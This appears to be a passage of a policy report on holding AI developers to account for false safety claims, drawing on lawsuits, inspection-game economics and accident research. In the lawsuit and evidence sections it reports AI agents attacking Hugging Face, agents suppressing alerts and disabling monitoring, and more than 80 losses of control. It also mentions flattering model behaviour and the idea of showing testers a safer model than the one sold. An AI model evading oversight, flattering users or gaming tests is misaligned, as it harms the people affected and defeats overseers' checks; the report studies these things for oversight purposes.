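This theory has succeeded in California before. In 2000 local governments in the state sued paint manufacturers, accusing them of promoting lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was poisonous. The companies settled in 2019 for $305 million. But other courts have resisted using nuisance law as a general remedy for dangerous products. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it held that nuisance law should not be extended in this way.

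OpenAI can point out that lead paint had already poisoned children, while the known damage at Hugging Face was modest. Bonta's case depends more on the risk of future harm. A judge may well accept that repeated escapes are a continuing danger, particularly if discovery shows that many of the 80 were serious. If most were trivial, the nuisance claim will be much weaker than the deception claim.

Four nonprofits went further than California in a lawsuit they filed against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies in the week before Bonta sued. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the developers have "no realistic plan" to prevent harm from systems they neither fully understand nor reliably control. Unlike an attorney general, private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property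 because of the practice they are challenging.

Much of the nonprofits' evidence consists of the companies' own warnings. The complaint quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. It also cites a November filing in which Anthropic warned securities regulators that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The nonprofits use the developers' candor to show that they knew of the danger. Bonta's theory, by contrast, is that OpenAI was too reassuring.

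### Other states

Florida had sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, in a case about ChatGPT rather than internal testing. The Florida Attorney General alleges that the company falsely assured users that the chatbot was safe and played down its dangerous errors. The suit has ten counts, including four for deceptive and unfair trade practices and one for fraudulent misrepresentation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*. Florida wants up to $10,000 per violation, PPC Land (2026) reported, and wants Altman held personally liable.

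The Florida complaint cites two shootings in which the alleged gunmen reportedly asked ChatGPT questions while planning their crimes. OpenAI said that its models had repeatedly encouraged both people to seek real-world support and that it had cooperated with law enforcement, according to Action News Jax. The company also said it was adding more safeguards for minors, including a tool that predicts a user's age, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. Florida opened a separate criminal investigation in April.

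Florida asked for a temporary injunction on September 28, nearly four months after suing, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Such an order can change a company's behavior before trial, but a judge usually grants one only if the state seems likely to win and waiting would cause serious harm.

At least eight more states sued OpenAI in October. Boone reports that they accuse the company of hurting children and of deceiving adults with a product that gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia, and coaches people to harm themselves or others. Part of the alleged deception is the chatbot's manner, which the states say imitates compassion while preying on vulnerable users. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the model.

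These suits fit consumer-protection law better than California's does, because the people allegedly harmed used the product and many will have seen what OpenAI said about it. But the suits are a weaker test of whether courts can police claims about catastrophic risk. Checking those claims requires test logs that nobody outside OpenAI can look at, whereas a parent can find an alarming conversation on a child's phone.

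States can share the cost of investigating. A coalition of attorneys general was seeking information from OpenAI in June, and the company said it was cooperating, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). One state typically leads such an investigation and serves a single subpoena so that all members work from the same evidence, according to theinnovationattorney's *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*. California has also tried to build its own expertise. In 2025 Bonta announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Cease, Weaver and colleagues' *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (2025).

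### Federal cases on false AI claims

Federal agencies have pursued false claims about AI for several years, mostly against small companies whose claims were easy to test. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against Workado, which had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. In independent tests on general text, the tool was right 53% of the time, little better than chance. DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 after the FTC alleged that it had never tested whether the product performed as well as a human lawyer.

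The DoNotPay case shows the most useful feature of the FTC's approach, which is that a business must already have reasonable evidence for a factual claim when it makes one. The FTC can therefore ask what evidence a developer had when it called its safeguards strong, without having to prove that they are weak. A developer that had no evidence has broken this rule even if the safeguards work.

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek large penalties if the company violates it. Facebook accepted an order about its privacy claims in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating it.

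An agency can also drop an order when politics change. In 2024 the FTC issued an order restricting Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. In December 2025, under new leadership, the agency set the order aside, calling it an unjustified burden on innovation. Less than a year later it sent its long subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. When enforcement depends on an agency's discretion, it can become stricter or more lenient without any change in the law.

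Securities law protects investors from similar claims. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid the SEC a combined $400,000 for overstating their use of AI. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud. They alleged that he raised more than $42 million by saying that AI completed customers' purchases, when overseas workers completed them by hand.

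None of those companies trained frontier models, but the same law applies to a frontier developer that sells shares to the public. If its registration statement, the document describing the business to investors, contains a material falsehood, investors who lose money can sue, and the company generally can't defend itself by saying the mistake was innocent. This rule is stricter than SB 53, and it explains why Anthropic would volunteer a warning as alarming as the one about insurance. The warning helps protect the company from its shareholders, but it also gave the nonprofits something to quote against the company.

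But investors' interests differ from the public's. A false claim about pathogen tests might barely affect the share price for years, and if the price never falls, shareholders have no loss to recover.

### Europe's new powers

The European Union's AI Office can do directly some of what Bonta had to ask a court for. The European Commission can fine a developer of a general-purpose model for refusing to supply requested information or for supplying incomplete or misleading information. The maximum fine is the same as for breaking the AI Act's main duties. The Commission can also restrict a model or order it off the market. A response to the Commission like the one Bonta attributes to OpenAI could therefore be a violation in itself, without proof that the developer had misled anyone about safety.

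These powers were only four months old at the start of December 2026, and the Commission works slowly in contested cases. It opened proceedings against the social network X under a different law, the Digital Services Act, in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, €120 million, two years later. Part of that fine was for deception, because X had sold blue check marks that users took as proof of identity. Anyone could see those check marks on the site, whereas a case about a developer's internal tests would need much more investigation.

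### Slow cases and borrowed evidence

California moved quickly by legal standards, suing 18 weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended. Resolving a case can take much longer. The pelvic mesh case took almost four years to reach a judgment and nearly seven to exhaust the appeals, and the lead paint case took 19 years. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra in the four months before the lawsuit, so a verdict in 2030 would concern models that few people still used. An order about how OpenAI tests its models could still be useful then.

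California also depended heavily on what others had already revealed.

| Evidence | How it came out |
|---|---|
| The intrusion at Hugging Face | Hugging Face caught it and announced it |
| About 1,200 agents sharing a message board, 700 of which attacked | Outside researchers found this in records that OpenAI chose to give them |
| Agents inside OpenAI that suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring | OpenAI reported it in October |
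| More than 80 losses of control | OpenAI told the attorney general's office |

Only the last of these came from the state's own inquiry. It is important because neither OpenAI's reports nor the researchers' study had given the public a total. But a more secretive company would have given Bonta less to start from. He might not have known which incidents to ask about, and without Hugging Face's announcement he might not have known to ask at all.

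Investigators can sometimes get results without going to court. When OpenAI wanted to restructure its business, California Attorney General Bonta's office investigated the plan. After long negotiations he obtained concessions, including an assurance that "safety will be prioritized", according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). His lawsuit now accuses the company of putting growth and rapid development first. Bonta had less leverage a year after the restructuring talks, when OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models on September 25. The company ended the pause on October 1, the day after he served his subpoena, so the subpoena evidently didn't prolong it.

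## Why would deliberate deception survive regulation?

An AI developer that lies about its safety tests risks fines, lawsuits and exposure by its own staff. Some may still lie, because the gain can be large and they might not be caught. Economists have studied this kind of decision since the 1960s, and their models help show which legal changes would reduce deception and which would mainly save the regulator work.

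### Deterrence as a calculation

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1968), the standard starting point, assumes that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money. A higher chance of conviction or a harsher punishment therefore reduces the number of offenses. Likelihood and severity are interchangeable to an offender who cares only about the average result. For example, a 50% chance of losing $20 million and a 10% chance of losing $100 million both cost $10 million on average.

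Catching offenders is expensive, while raising a fine costs the government almost nothing. If deterrence depended only on an offender's average loss, the cheapest policy would be to catch very few offenders and fine them enormous amounts. Becker did not think this was always wise. He cited evidence suggesting that offenders responded more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment, and he noted that judges and juries may be reluctant to convict when punishments are severe. A company also can't pay a fine larger than the value of what it owns.

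This approach assumes that the chance of getting caught doesn't depend on the regulator's choices. But it depends on where the regulator sends its inspectors, and the regulator will send fewer to places where it expects to find nothing.

### The inspection game

Suppose a developer has bad test results that it can either report or conceal. If it conceals them and nobody finds out, it gains $g$, perhaps by releasing its model on time. If the regulator catches it, it loses $F$. The regulator pays $c$ to inspect and gains $b$ if it catches a concealer. For now, assume an inspection always finds the truth.

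| | Regulator inspects | Regulator doesn't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer conceals** | Developer $-F$, regulator $b-c$ | Developer $g$, regulator 0 |
| **Developer reports honestly** | Developer 0, regulator $-c$ | Developer 0, regulator 0 |

If catching a deceptive developer is worth more than an inspection costs, no cell in this table is stable. A developer that expects an inspection will be honest, but then the regulator has no reason to inspect. Once the regulator stops inspecting, the developer has a reason to conceal, which gives the regulator a reason to resume inspections.

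The only equilibrium is for both sides to be unpredictable. The regulator inspects with a probability $q$ that makes concealment and honesty equally attractive to the developer. The developer conceals with a probability $p$ that makes an inspection just worth its cost:

$$(1-q)g - qF = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = \frac{g}{g+F}$$

$$pb - c = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{c}{b}$$

If an inspection costs $2 million and catching a concealer is worth $20 million, the developer conceals bad results 10% of the time. The penalty $F$ affects how often the regulator inspects, but it does not appear in the formula for concealment. With a gain of $50 million, raising the penalty has this effect:

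| Developer's loss if caught | Regulator inspects | Developer conceals |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 50% of the time | 10% of the time |
| $450 million | 10% of the time | 10% of the time |

This odd result comes from Tsebelis (1989), *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*. A higher penalty deters developers at first. The regulator then finds fewer violations and moves its inspectors elsewhere, which makes concealment attractive again. Tsebelis called ignoring the regulator's response the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone on his island until he saw a footprint. He applied the argument to regulated industries as well as to drivers and police.

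In this model, a government can reduce concealment only by changing the regulator's payoffs. If legislators gave inspectors direct access to test logs and thereby halved the cost of an inspection to $1 million, concealment would fall to 5%. If new leaders at the agency cared less about such cases and $b$ fell to $4 million, concealment would rise to 50%. When a catch is worth less than an inspection costs, the regulator never inspects, so the developer always conceals.

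Real people are less calculating than this. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) reports an experiment at the University of Leipzig in which 196 people played a similar game for 30 rounds. Half of them could steal from each other, and each potential thief had an inspector who could pay to check for theft. A theft gained the thief 5 points, and the punishment if caught was 6 points in some rounds and 25 in others.

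In theory, the harsher punishment should have cut inspections from 83% to 20% and left theft at 50%. Both fell, and theft fell more than inspections did. When the punishment was high, inspectors checked more often than the theory predicted, which made stealing unprofitable. Rauhut and Junker concluded that punishment deters crime because people are imperfect strategists.

This is a good reason not to take Tsebelis's result literally, but a developer's lawyers may be better strategists than participants in a laboratory experiment. Also, the inspectors in Leipzig learned after every round whether their partner had stolen, even if they hadn't checked. A regulator that skips an inspection usually learns nothing, and may mistake successful concealment for good behavior.

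### A regulator that commits itself

The usual reply to Tsebelis is that a regulator can promise to inspect at a fixed rate and keep inspecting even when it finds nothing. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, analyzed an inspector who announces the probability of an inspection in advance. If that probability is even slightly above $g/(g+F)$, the developer does better by always being honest.

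Tsebelis believed that his result would hold even if the police moved first, because police who found no crime would cut back their patrols. Many agencies plausibly behave this way, but the argument assumes that they can't commit to keep patrolling. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) shows that an inspector who can make a binding commitment does better than one who can't, even while inspecting at the same rate.

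The table above leaves out the harm that concealment does, and the gain comes from preventing that harm. Suppose each concealment does $20 million of harm, and catching it undoes all of it. Without a commitment, harm and inspections together cost the regulator an average of $2 million per case. With a penalty of $50 million, a regulator committed to inspecting just over half of all cases would prevent concealment at a cost of about $1 million per case. With a penalty of $450 million, it would need to inspect only slightly more than a tenth of cases, at a cost of about $200,000 per case. A higher penalty therefore helps a committed regulator by making honesty cheaper to enforce.

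Legislators can make such a commitment by requiring inspections regardless of what the last one found, as Illinois will do with its annual audits. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) points out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An agency that depends on a yearly budget is in a weaker position because years without a scandal make it look overfunded.

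A commitment also fails if the developer can tell when the inspections are over. In the model von Stengel analyzes, the inspected party behaves only while inspections remain. Suppose a regulator has one surprise visit a year, the visit can detect only what is happening that month, and the penalty for getting caught equals the gain from concealment. His formula gives an 11 in 13 chance that the visit comes before December. After the visit, the developer can conceal safely for the rest of the year. Auditing old logs avoids much of this problem, provided nobody has altered them.

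Leshem and Tabbach (2012), in *Commitment versus Flexibility in Enforcement Games*, argue that regulators sometimes do better by waiting to see what an offender does. They give the example of oil spills, where an agency can judge the size of the damage before deciding how hard to investigate. This approach suits AI safety tests poorly, because an agency can't react to a failure it doesn't know about. But Leshem and Tabbach also find that committing to an enforcement policy in advance has little effect when sanctions are low, which does apply to AI.

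### When an inspection can miss the truth

An inspector may read thousands of documents without finding the one that matters. Let $d$ be the probability that an inspection finds the truth. Even if the regulator inspects every time, honesty pays only if the developer's expected loss exceeds its expected gain:

$$dF > (1-d)g \quad\Rightarrow\quad d > \frac{g}{g+F}$$

For a developer that would gain $50 million by concealing bad results, the inspection has to be at least this reliable:

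| Developer's loss if caught | Lowest chance of detection that deters |
|---|---|
| $1 million | 98% |
| $10 million | 83% |
| $50 million | 50% |
| $300 million | 14% |
| $950 million | 5% |

If the regulator inspects only half the time, these percentages double. If the loss is $50 million, the developer would then be no better off being honest than deceiving, even if every inspection were perfect. If the loss is smaller, no inspections at that rate could deter the developer.

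All these figures are illustrative. Nobody outside a company knows what it would gain by hiding a particular test result, and for a developer racing a competitor the gain could be far more than $50 million. The first row uses the maximum penalty for a single violation of California's SB 53, but a famous company would lose much more than that if it were caught in a serious lie. It might lose customers and staff, or face penalties for several violations or an injunction that delayed its next model. Its executives might be personally liable. The calculation also leaves out that many people don't want to lie, however much they would gain.

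Imperfect inspections also limit Tsebelis's result, because higher penalties do reduce deception where existing ones are too low for any amount of inspection to deter. Suppose an inspection works half the time and the developer would lose only $1 million if caught. Even constant inspection can't deter it, so it always conceals. Raising the loss to $100 million makes deterrence possible, and concealment in the inspection game drops to 20%. That is double the 10% rate when inspections always worked, because the regulator now needs twice as many inspections per catch. Raising the loss again, to $1 billion, leaves concealment at 20%.

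Inspections of AI developers may be unreliable. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn that it is hard to confirm that an evaluator has tested the right model. Even with the right model, many important properties may remain impossible to verify because the science of AI evaluation is so young. Scher and Thiergart were considering governments that cheat on treaties, which are more capable opponents than a company, but the limits of evaluation science apply equally whether or not a company is honest.

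Some remedies work on people instead of models. Scher suggests having five or more employees from different divisions sign a statement that their organization is complying, so more people would have to take part in a lie. He also points to the SEC, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He proposes these methods for enforcing a ban on some AI research, but they would also work against false safety claims.

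Even a loss large enough to deter a company may not deter the person who decides to lie. An executive might get a bonus for a timely release and leave before anyone discovers the problem, and the shareholders would then pay the fine.

### How much corporate fraud goes undetected

Large American companies face more checks on their accounts than AI developers do on their safety claims. They must hire auditors, they answer to the SEC, and specialist lawyers look for grounds to sue whenever a share price collapses. A good estimate of how much fraud survives these checks would suggest how much deception to expect under a mature system of AI regulation.

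Undetected fraud is hard to count, but the economists who studied whistleblowers at American companies used the collapse of Enron to estimate it. Enron, an energy company, collapsed in late 2001 in an accounting scandal that also destroyed its auditor, Arthur Andersen. About a fifth of large American public companies had been using Andersen and had to find new auditors, who had good reason to look for problems. Journalists and investors were suspicious of these companies too.

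Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, compared frauds that came to light at these companies with those at companies that had used other auditors. They counted only frauds that began before the end of November 2001, so the extra scrutiny could not have deterred them. If both groups had committed fraud equally often, and if the scrutiny exposed every fraud among Andersen's clients, then the normal detection rate is:

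$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{\text{share of other companies exposed}}{\text{share of Andersen's clients exposed}}$$

For example, if fraud came to light at 1% of other companies and 3% of Andersen's clients, the other companies' auditors and regulators had caught only a third of it. The actual results depended on the kind of misconduct:

| Type of misconduct | Estimated share detected |
|---|---|
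| Securities fraud exposed by auditors | 29% |
| Accounts that companies had to correct | 34% |
| Securities fraud of all kinds | 47% |
| Cases that led to SEC accounting enforcement | 52% |

Dyck and colleagues consider the first two the most reliable and use their average, which the paper gives as 33% after rounding, with a margin of error from 24% to 45%. From this they estimate that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year, and that fraud destroys 1.6% of the value of American public companies each year.

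Both assumptions are open to question. Given Andersen's reputation, its clients may have been unusually dishonest. They looked no worse than other companies on eight measures covering 1998 to 2000, although about twice as large a share of them were utilities. The second assumption is surely too strong, because even hostile auditors miss things. If these auditors missed some fraud, the true detection rate is lower than a third and fraud is more common than the study estimates.

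A more serious doubt is whether everything the researchers counted as fraud was deliberate. The companies settled the cases before a verdict, so no court established that anyone had meant to deceive. After Enron, nervous auditors may also have reported borderline accounting that they would once have accepted, which would make ordinary auditors look worse at finding fraud than they were. The estimates have also changed since a draft of the paper (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014), which put the detection rate at a quarter and the share of companies engaged in fraud at one in seven.

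Even so, the study makes it hard to believe that regulating AI developers will expose most deliberate deception. If regulators caught 33% of it, in line with the study's estimate, a developer would have to expect to lose more than twice its gain if caught for deception to be unprofitable, or more than $100 million on a gain of $50 million. The odds of detection may be better for frontier developers, because there are only a few of them and journalists and competitors watch them closely. But safety tests have no agreed standards like those accountants use for a company's books, which may make deception harder to detect.

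### Volkswagen's emissions tests

Regulators can inspect every product and still miss deception if the company knows how the inspection works. In the mid-2000s, Volkswagen wanted to sell diesel cars in the United States, which had strict limits on nitrogen oxides, pollutants that damage the lungs. Its engineers couldn't meet the limits with a car they thought Americans would buy, so they programmed the cars to cheat on emissions tests.

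Official emissions tests were done indoors, with the car's wheels turning on rollers. Volkswagen's software checked for signs of a test, including the steering wheel's position, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. It ran the pollution controls fully during a test and weakened them on the road, where some models emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. Volkswagen installed such software in nearly 600,000 cars in the United States and about 11 million worldwide.

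Researchers exposed Volkswagen's emissions fraud by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, hoped to show that diesel cars in America were cleaner than those in Europe. It hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure the emissions of three cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. In 2014 they reported that two Volkswagens that had passed laboratory tests exceeded the nitrogen oxide limit on the road, a Jetta by 15 to 35 times and a Passat by 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

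Volkswagen told regulators that its cars' excess emissions had a technical cause and recalled the cars for a software update. California's air regulator tested the updated cars and found that they still polluted too much. Volkswagen admitted the cheating in September 2015, after American regulators said they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. It pleaded guilty to federal crimes in 2017 and paid a $2.8 billion criminal fine. Fines, compensation and repairs eventually cost it more than €30 billion, and two employees went to prison in the United States.

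In terms of the inspection game, the government checked every model before sale, but the official test had almost no chance of detecting the cheating. The threat of an enormous loss didn't deter Volkswagen, probably because those involved didn't expect to get caught or to pay so much if they were. When shareholders sued, Volkswagen argued that earlier American cases had given it reason to expect a modest fine. Hyundai and Kia, for example, had agreed in 2014 to pay a $100 million penalty after overstating the fuel economy of more than a million cars.

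Truck engine makers had already settled with the US government in 1998 over similar software, which weakened pollution controls on the road. Regulators knew such cheating was possible, but they kept relying on a predictable test for cars.

An AI developer could similarly give testers a more cautious model than the one it sells. Testers could check for this by using the product through an ordinary customer account without telling the company, which is the equivalent of driving the car on the road. This works only for public models. For others, Scher and Thiergart suggest running tests on secure hardware that can confirm the model is the same one the developer is using, although current chips may not withstand a determined attacker.

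### Choosing which AI scores to publish

AI developers have already taken advantage of a public test in a less serious way. Chatbot Arena, a popular website, asks visitors to compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, then ranks the models based on the votes. A high rank is good publicity, and companies often mention it when they release a model.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these comparisons and found that a few large companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions in the months before it released Llama 4 in April 2025.

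A company can gain from publishing only its best score even if its versions are equally good, because the scores are partly luck. When the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, the scores differed by 17 points. If luck typically moves a score by 10 points in either direction, the best of 27 identical models will score about 20 points above its true level on average. Each score accurately records the votes, but a reader who sees only the best one gets a false impression, as with the selective announcement of eight successful pathogen tests.

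Besides picking a lucky score, Meta reached second place with an experimental version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation. The version it released to the public later ranked 32nd. Meta's announcement had mentioned the experimental version, but the site's operators said the company should have made the difference clearer. A Meta executive denied a separate rumor that the company had trained its models on test questions. In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit".

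The site's operators disputed much of the study. They said that any developer could ask for private testing, that their policy on it was public, and that they published scores only for models a company had released. They also argued that new votes after a release would gradually correct a lucky score. That is a good answer to the problem of luck, but it is less convincing about publicity, since most news coverage appears in the first few days. A Google DeepMind researcher objected that the study had overcounted his company's private tests of one model, and one of the study's authors promised a correction.

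The comparison with Volkswagen is limited. Volkswagen broke the law and polluted the air, while the AI companies used an option that a private website offered them. Trying many versions is also a normal part of developing a product. Chatbot Arena measures which answers people like, which has little to do with whether a model is dangerous. Anyone could also try the downloadable Llama 4 model and see how it compared, which a customer can't do with a pathogen test.

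The case is better evidence of how companies behave when they can choose which results to publish. Singh and colleagues recommended that Chatbot Arena limit the number of private versions and stop companies from withdrawing scores. A regulator could similarly require developers to register each safety test before running it and to report every result. Selective reporting would then be a violation instead of a matter of presentation. But Chatbot Arena has a record of every version it tests, while a developer runs most of its safety tests on its own computers. If an unregistered test went badly, the only record would be in the company's own logs.

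## Why would honest mistakes survive regulation?

A developer could register every safety test, publish every result, open its logs to auditors, and still tell the public that a dangerous model is safe if its staff were honestly mistaken. Inspectors would have trouble finding the error because nobody in the company would know about it. Researchers who study accidents in nuclear plants, spacecraft and aircraft have long asked why careful organizations make such errors, and they disagree about how many are preventable.

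### Small failures that combine

In 1979 more than half of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. *Accidents, Normal*, by the sociologist Charles Perrow, traces the accident to four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any of them alone, but together they produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made things worse. A colleague who arrived about two hours into the accident saw what was wrong, which probably saved the rest of the core.

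Perrow calls this a "normal accident" because such accidents are unavoidable in certain systems, even if they are rare. These systems are complex, meaning their parts can interact in ways nobody expected. They are also tightly coupled, meaning trouble in one part spreads to others before anyone can step in.

| | Loosely coupled | Tightly coupled |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple interactions** | Most factories: a broken machine is easy to spot, and there is time to fix it | A dam: the failure is easy to understand but may be impossible to stop |
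| **Complex interactions** | A university: surprises are common, but there is time to replace a teacher or reverse a decision | A nuclear plant: operators may not understand a failure until it has spread |

Adding safeguards doesn't always help, because each one is another part that can fail. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that society should redesign, shrink or abandon systems that are complex, tightly coupled and capable of catastrophe, and later wrote in The Montreal Review's *Normal Accidents* that perhaps such a system "should not exist".

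Perrow's theory of normal accidents covers fewer disasters than people often assume. He says that the Bhopal gas leak, the Chernobyl explosion and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger were not normal accidents, because people made large, avoidable mistakes. He thinks ordinary, preventable failures are far more common, and he attributes them to pressure to produce, investigations that blame the lowest-ranking operator, and companies' ability to leave the public with the cost. Regulators can do something about all three. A developer that blamed every failure on the complexity of AI would be misusing the theory.

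### Does the theory fit AI?

Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, argues that many AI systems may be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear plants. Operators can't fully see how these systems reach decisions, and when something goes wrong it may be unclear whether to blame the training data, a sensor or an attacker. AI systems can also act faster than a person can intervene. People tend to trust the automated systems they supervise too much, so adding a human supervisor may create only an appearance of control. Maas adds that operators may not recognize near misses, which makes it hard to learn from them.

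Maas was writing about systems already in use, such as trading software and weapons, and he allows for exceptions. If an AI system only advises people who have time to check its advice, the coupling is loose and they can catch many errors. By that standard, a chatbot that drafts contracts is closer to Perrow's university than to his reactor, while the reactor is the better comparison for a large group of agents with internet access, as the Hugging Face breach showed.

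Training a model also involves many parts that can interact unexpectedly. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. It said publicly that it had made several changes to the training, each of which had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model more prone to flattery. This is close to what Perrow describes, although the problem spread slowly enough for OpenAI to reverse it.

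OpenAI's account also describes a more ordinary mistake. The model had done well in automated tests and a trial with some users, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery. A few expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

### Getting used to a warning

NASA had much clearer warnings before it lost the space shuttle Challenger. Rubber seals called O-rings were supposed to stop hot gas from escaping through the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers had known since the late 1970s that the seals had problems, and gas had eroded some of them on earlier flights. On January 28, 1986, NASA launched Challenger in unusually cold weather, although engineers had warned the night before that cold could weaken the seals. The seals failed, and all seven astronauts died.

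The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying that decision. According to Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster* (2021), she found that managers thought the shuttle was safe to fly and had not knowingly taken a reckless gamble. Each time a seal was damaged, engineers studied the damage, made a repair and judged the remaining risk acceptable. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that the repairs seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning. Vaughan called this gradual acceptance of a known fault the "normalization of deviance".

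In *System Effects*, she describes in more detail how this happened. After a flight with damaged seals, the next flight often had little or no damage, which persuaded engineers that they had solved the problem. Some of the worst damage occurred in conditions so unusual that they didn't expect it to happen again. Other damage was so frequent that they came to see it as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted. Staff also believed that, because they had followed all the rules, they had done everything possible to make the flight safe.

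The same thing could happen at an AI developer. Suppose a model's safeguards fail two pathogen tests out of ten, and engineers fix both weaknesses before release. The next model fails two different tests, and they fix those too. After several releases with no known harm, two failures out of ten may look normal for a safe model. This could happen without anyone lying or any system card being inaccurate.

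Vaughan also explains why NASA's reviewers didn't stop the gradual acceptance of more risk. Everyone knew about the problem with the seals, and nobody was hiding it. But the reviewers depended on the engineers closest to the problem for data and analysis, and those engineers had already decided that the risk was acceptable. NASA's internal safety staff couldn't run their own tests. Its outside safety panel was independent but visited too rarely to notice a problem that NASA didn't describe as serious.

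A presidential commission was harsher on individual managers. It found that they had tended to solve problems internally without reporting them upward and had not done enough testing. The two explanations lead to different remedies, and NASA's later history supports Vaughan's. NASA moved or retired the managers responsible, rewrote its procedures and started recording every anomaly. The commission had recommended a safety office with its own funding and direct authority over all safety staff. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority, and local safety teams still got their money from the programs they were checking. In 2003 a piece of foam struck the shuttle Columbia during launch, and seven more astronauts died. Foam had been hitting shuttles for years, and NASA had come to accept it.

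Vaughan was on the staff of the Columbia investigation, which adopted much of her theory, so its report does not independently confirm the theory. But the parallel is close, and her theory is more useful to regulators than Perrow's. Normal accidents happen with little warning, while normalization takes years, which gives an outsider who can run separate tests a chance to object.

### Organizations that rarely fail

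Some researchers think Perrow and his followers are too gloomy. They studied what they call high-reliability organizations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which do dangerous work every day with few disasters. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the features these researchers consider important: leaders put safety first, several independent channels check important decisions, the people closest to a problem have the authority to act on it, and staff train constantly and study near misses. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, two leading writers on the subject, also advise managers to watch for weak signals and defer to experts, but OpenAI did neither when it overruled its testers in 2025.

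The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose the American nuclear arsenal because if high-reliability methods worked anywhere, they should have worked there. The military had strict discipline and generous funding, and everyone involved had an overwhelming reason to avoid an accident.

Sagan found a series of near misses, several of them from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. A guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a bear climbing the fence, mistaking it for an intruder, and the incident set off the wrong alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin. Pilots there ran to their aircraft, believing war might have started, until an officer drove onto the runway to stop them. The next day a base in California launched a test missile as originally scheduled. Leaders in Washington didn't know about the launch, although they were closely watching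 Soviet missiles in Cuba, according to a passage from Sagan's book in Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010).

In *Limits of safety*, a short summary of his research, Sagan blames complexity, tight coupling and the narrow interests of people inside the organizations, which limited what they learned from near misses. Perrow reports that the optimists' theory did worse in Sagan's test. The historian Campbell Craig, in *Testing Organisation Man*, goes further and takes Sagan's evidence to mean that an accident will probably cause a nuclear war at some point.

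But no accident has caused one yet. An optimist can reply that the officer on the runway was the kind of backup a reliable organization needs. Sagan gives more of the credit to luck and individual common sense. The lack of disasters so far can't settle the argument, because both theories predict that disasters will be rare.

Dulac and colleagues think both schools are partly wrong. They argue that the high-reliability researchers picked systems that aren't complex or tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. Air traffic controllers keep planes far apart so there is time to correct a mistake, and an aircraft carrier in peacetime can cancel its flights in bad weather. Two of the researchers wrote that staff in these organizations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". Dulac and colleagues also criticize Perrow for treating backup equipment as the only engineering remedy. Engineers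 can often remove a hazard or simplify a design, which makes a system safer and less complex.

AI developers are more like NASA than like an aircraft carrier, because they have significant gaps in their technical knowledge of their models, change those models every few months, and don't have safety as their main purpose. They can still copy some high-reliability habits, such as rewarding staff who report problems. But those habits work best when staff can tell that something has gone wrong, and staff at AI developers often can't.

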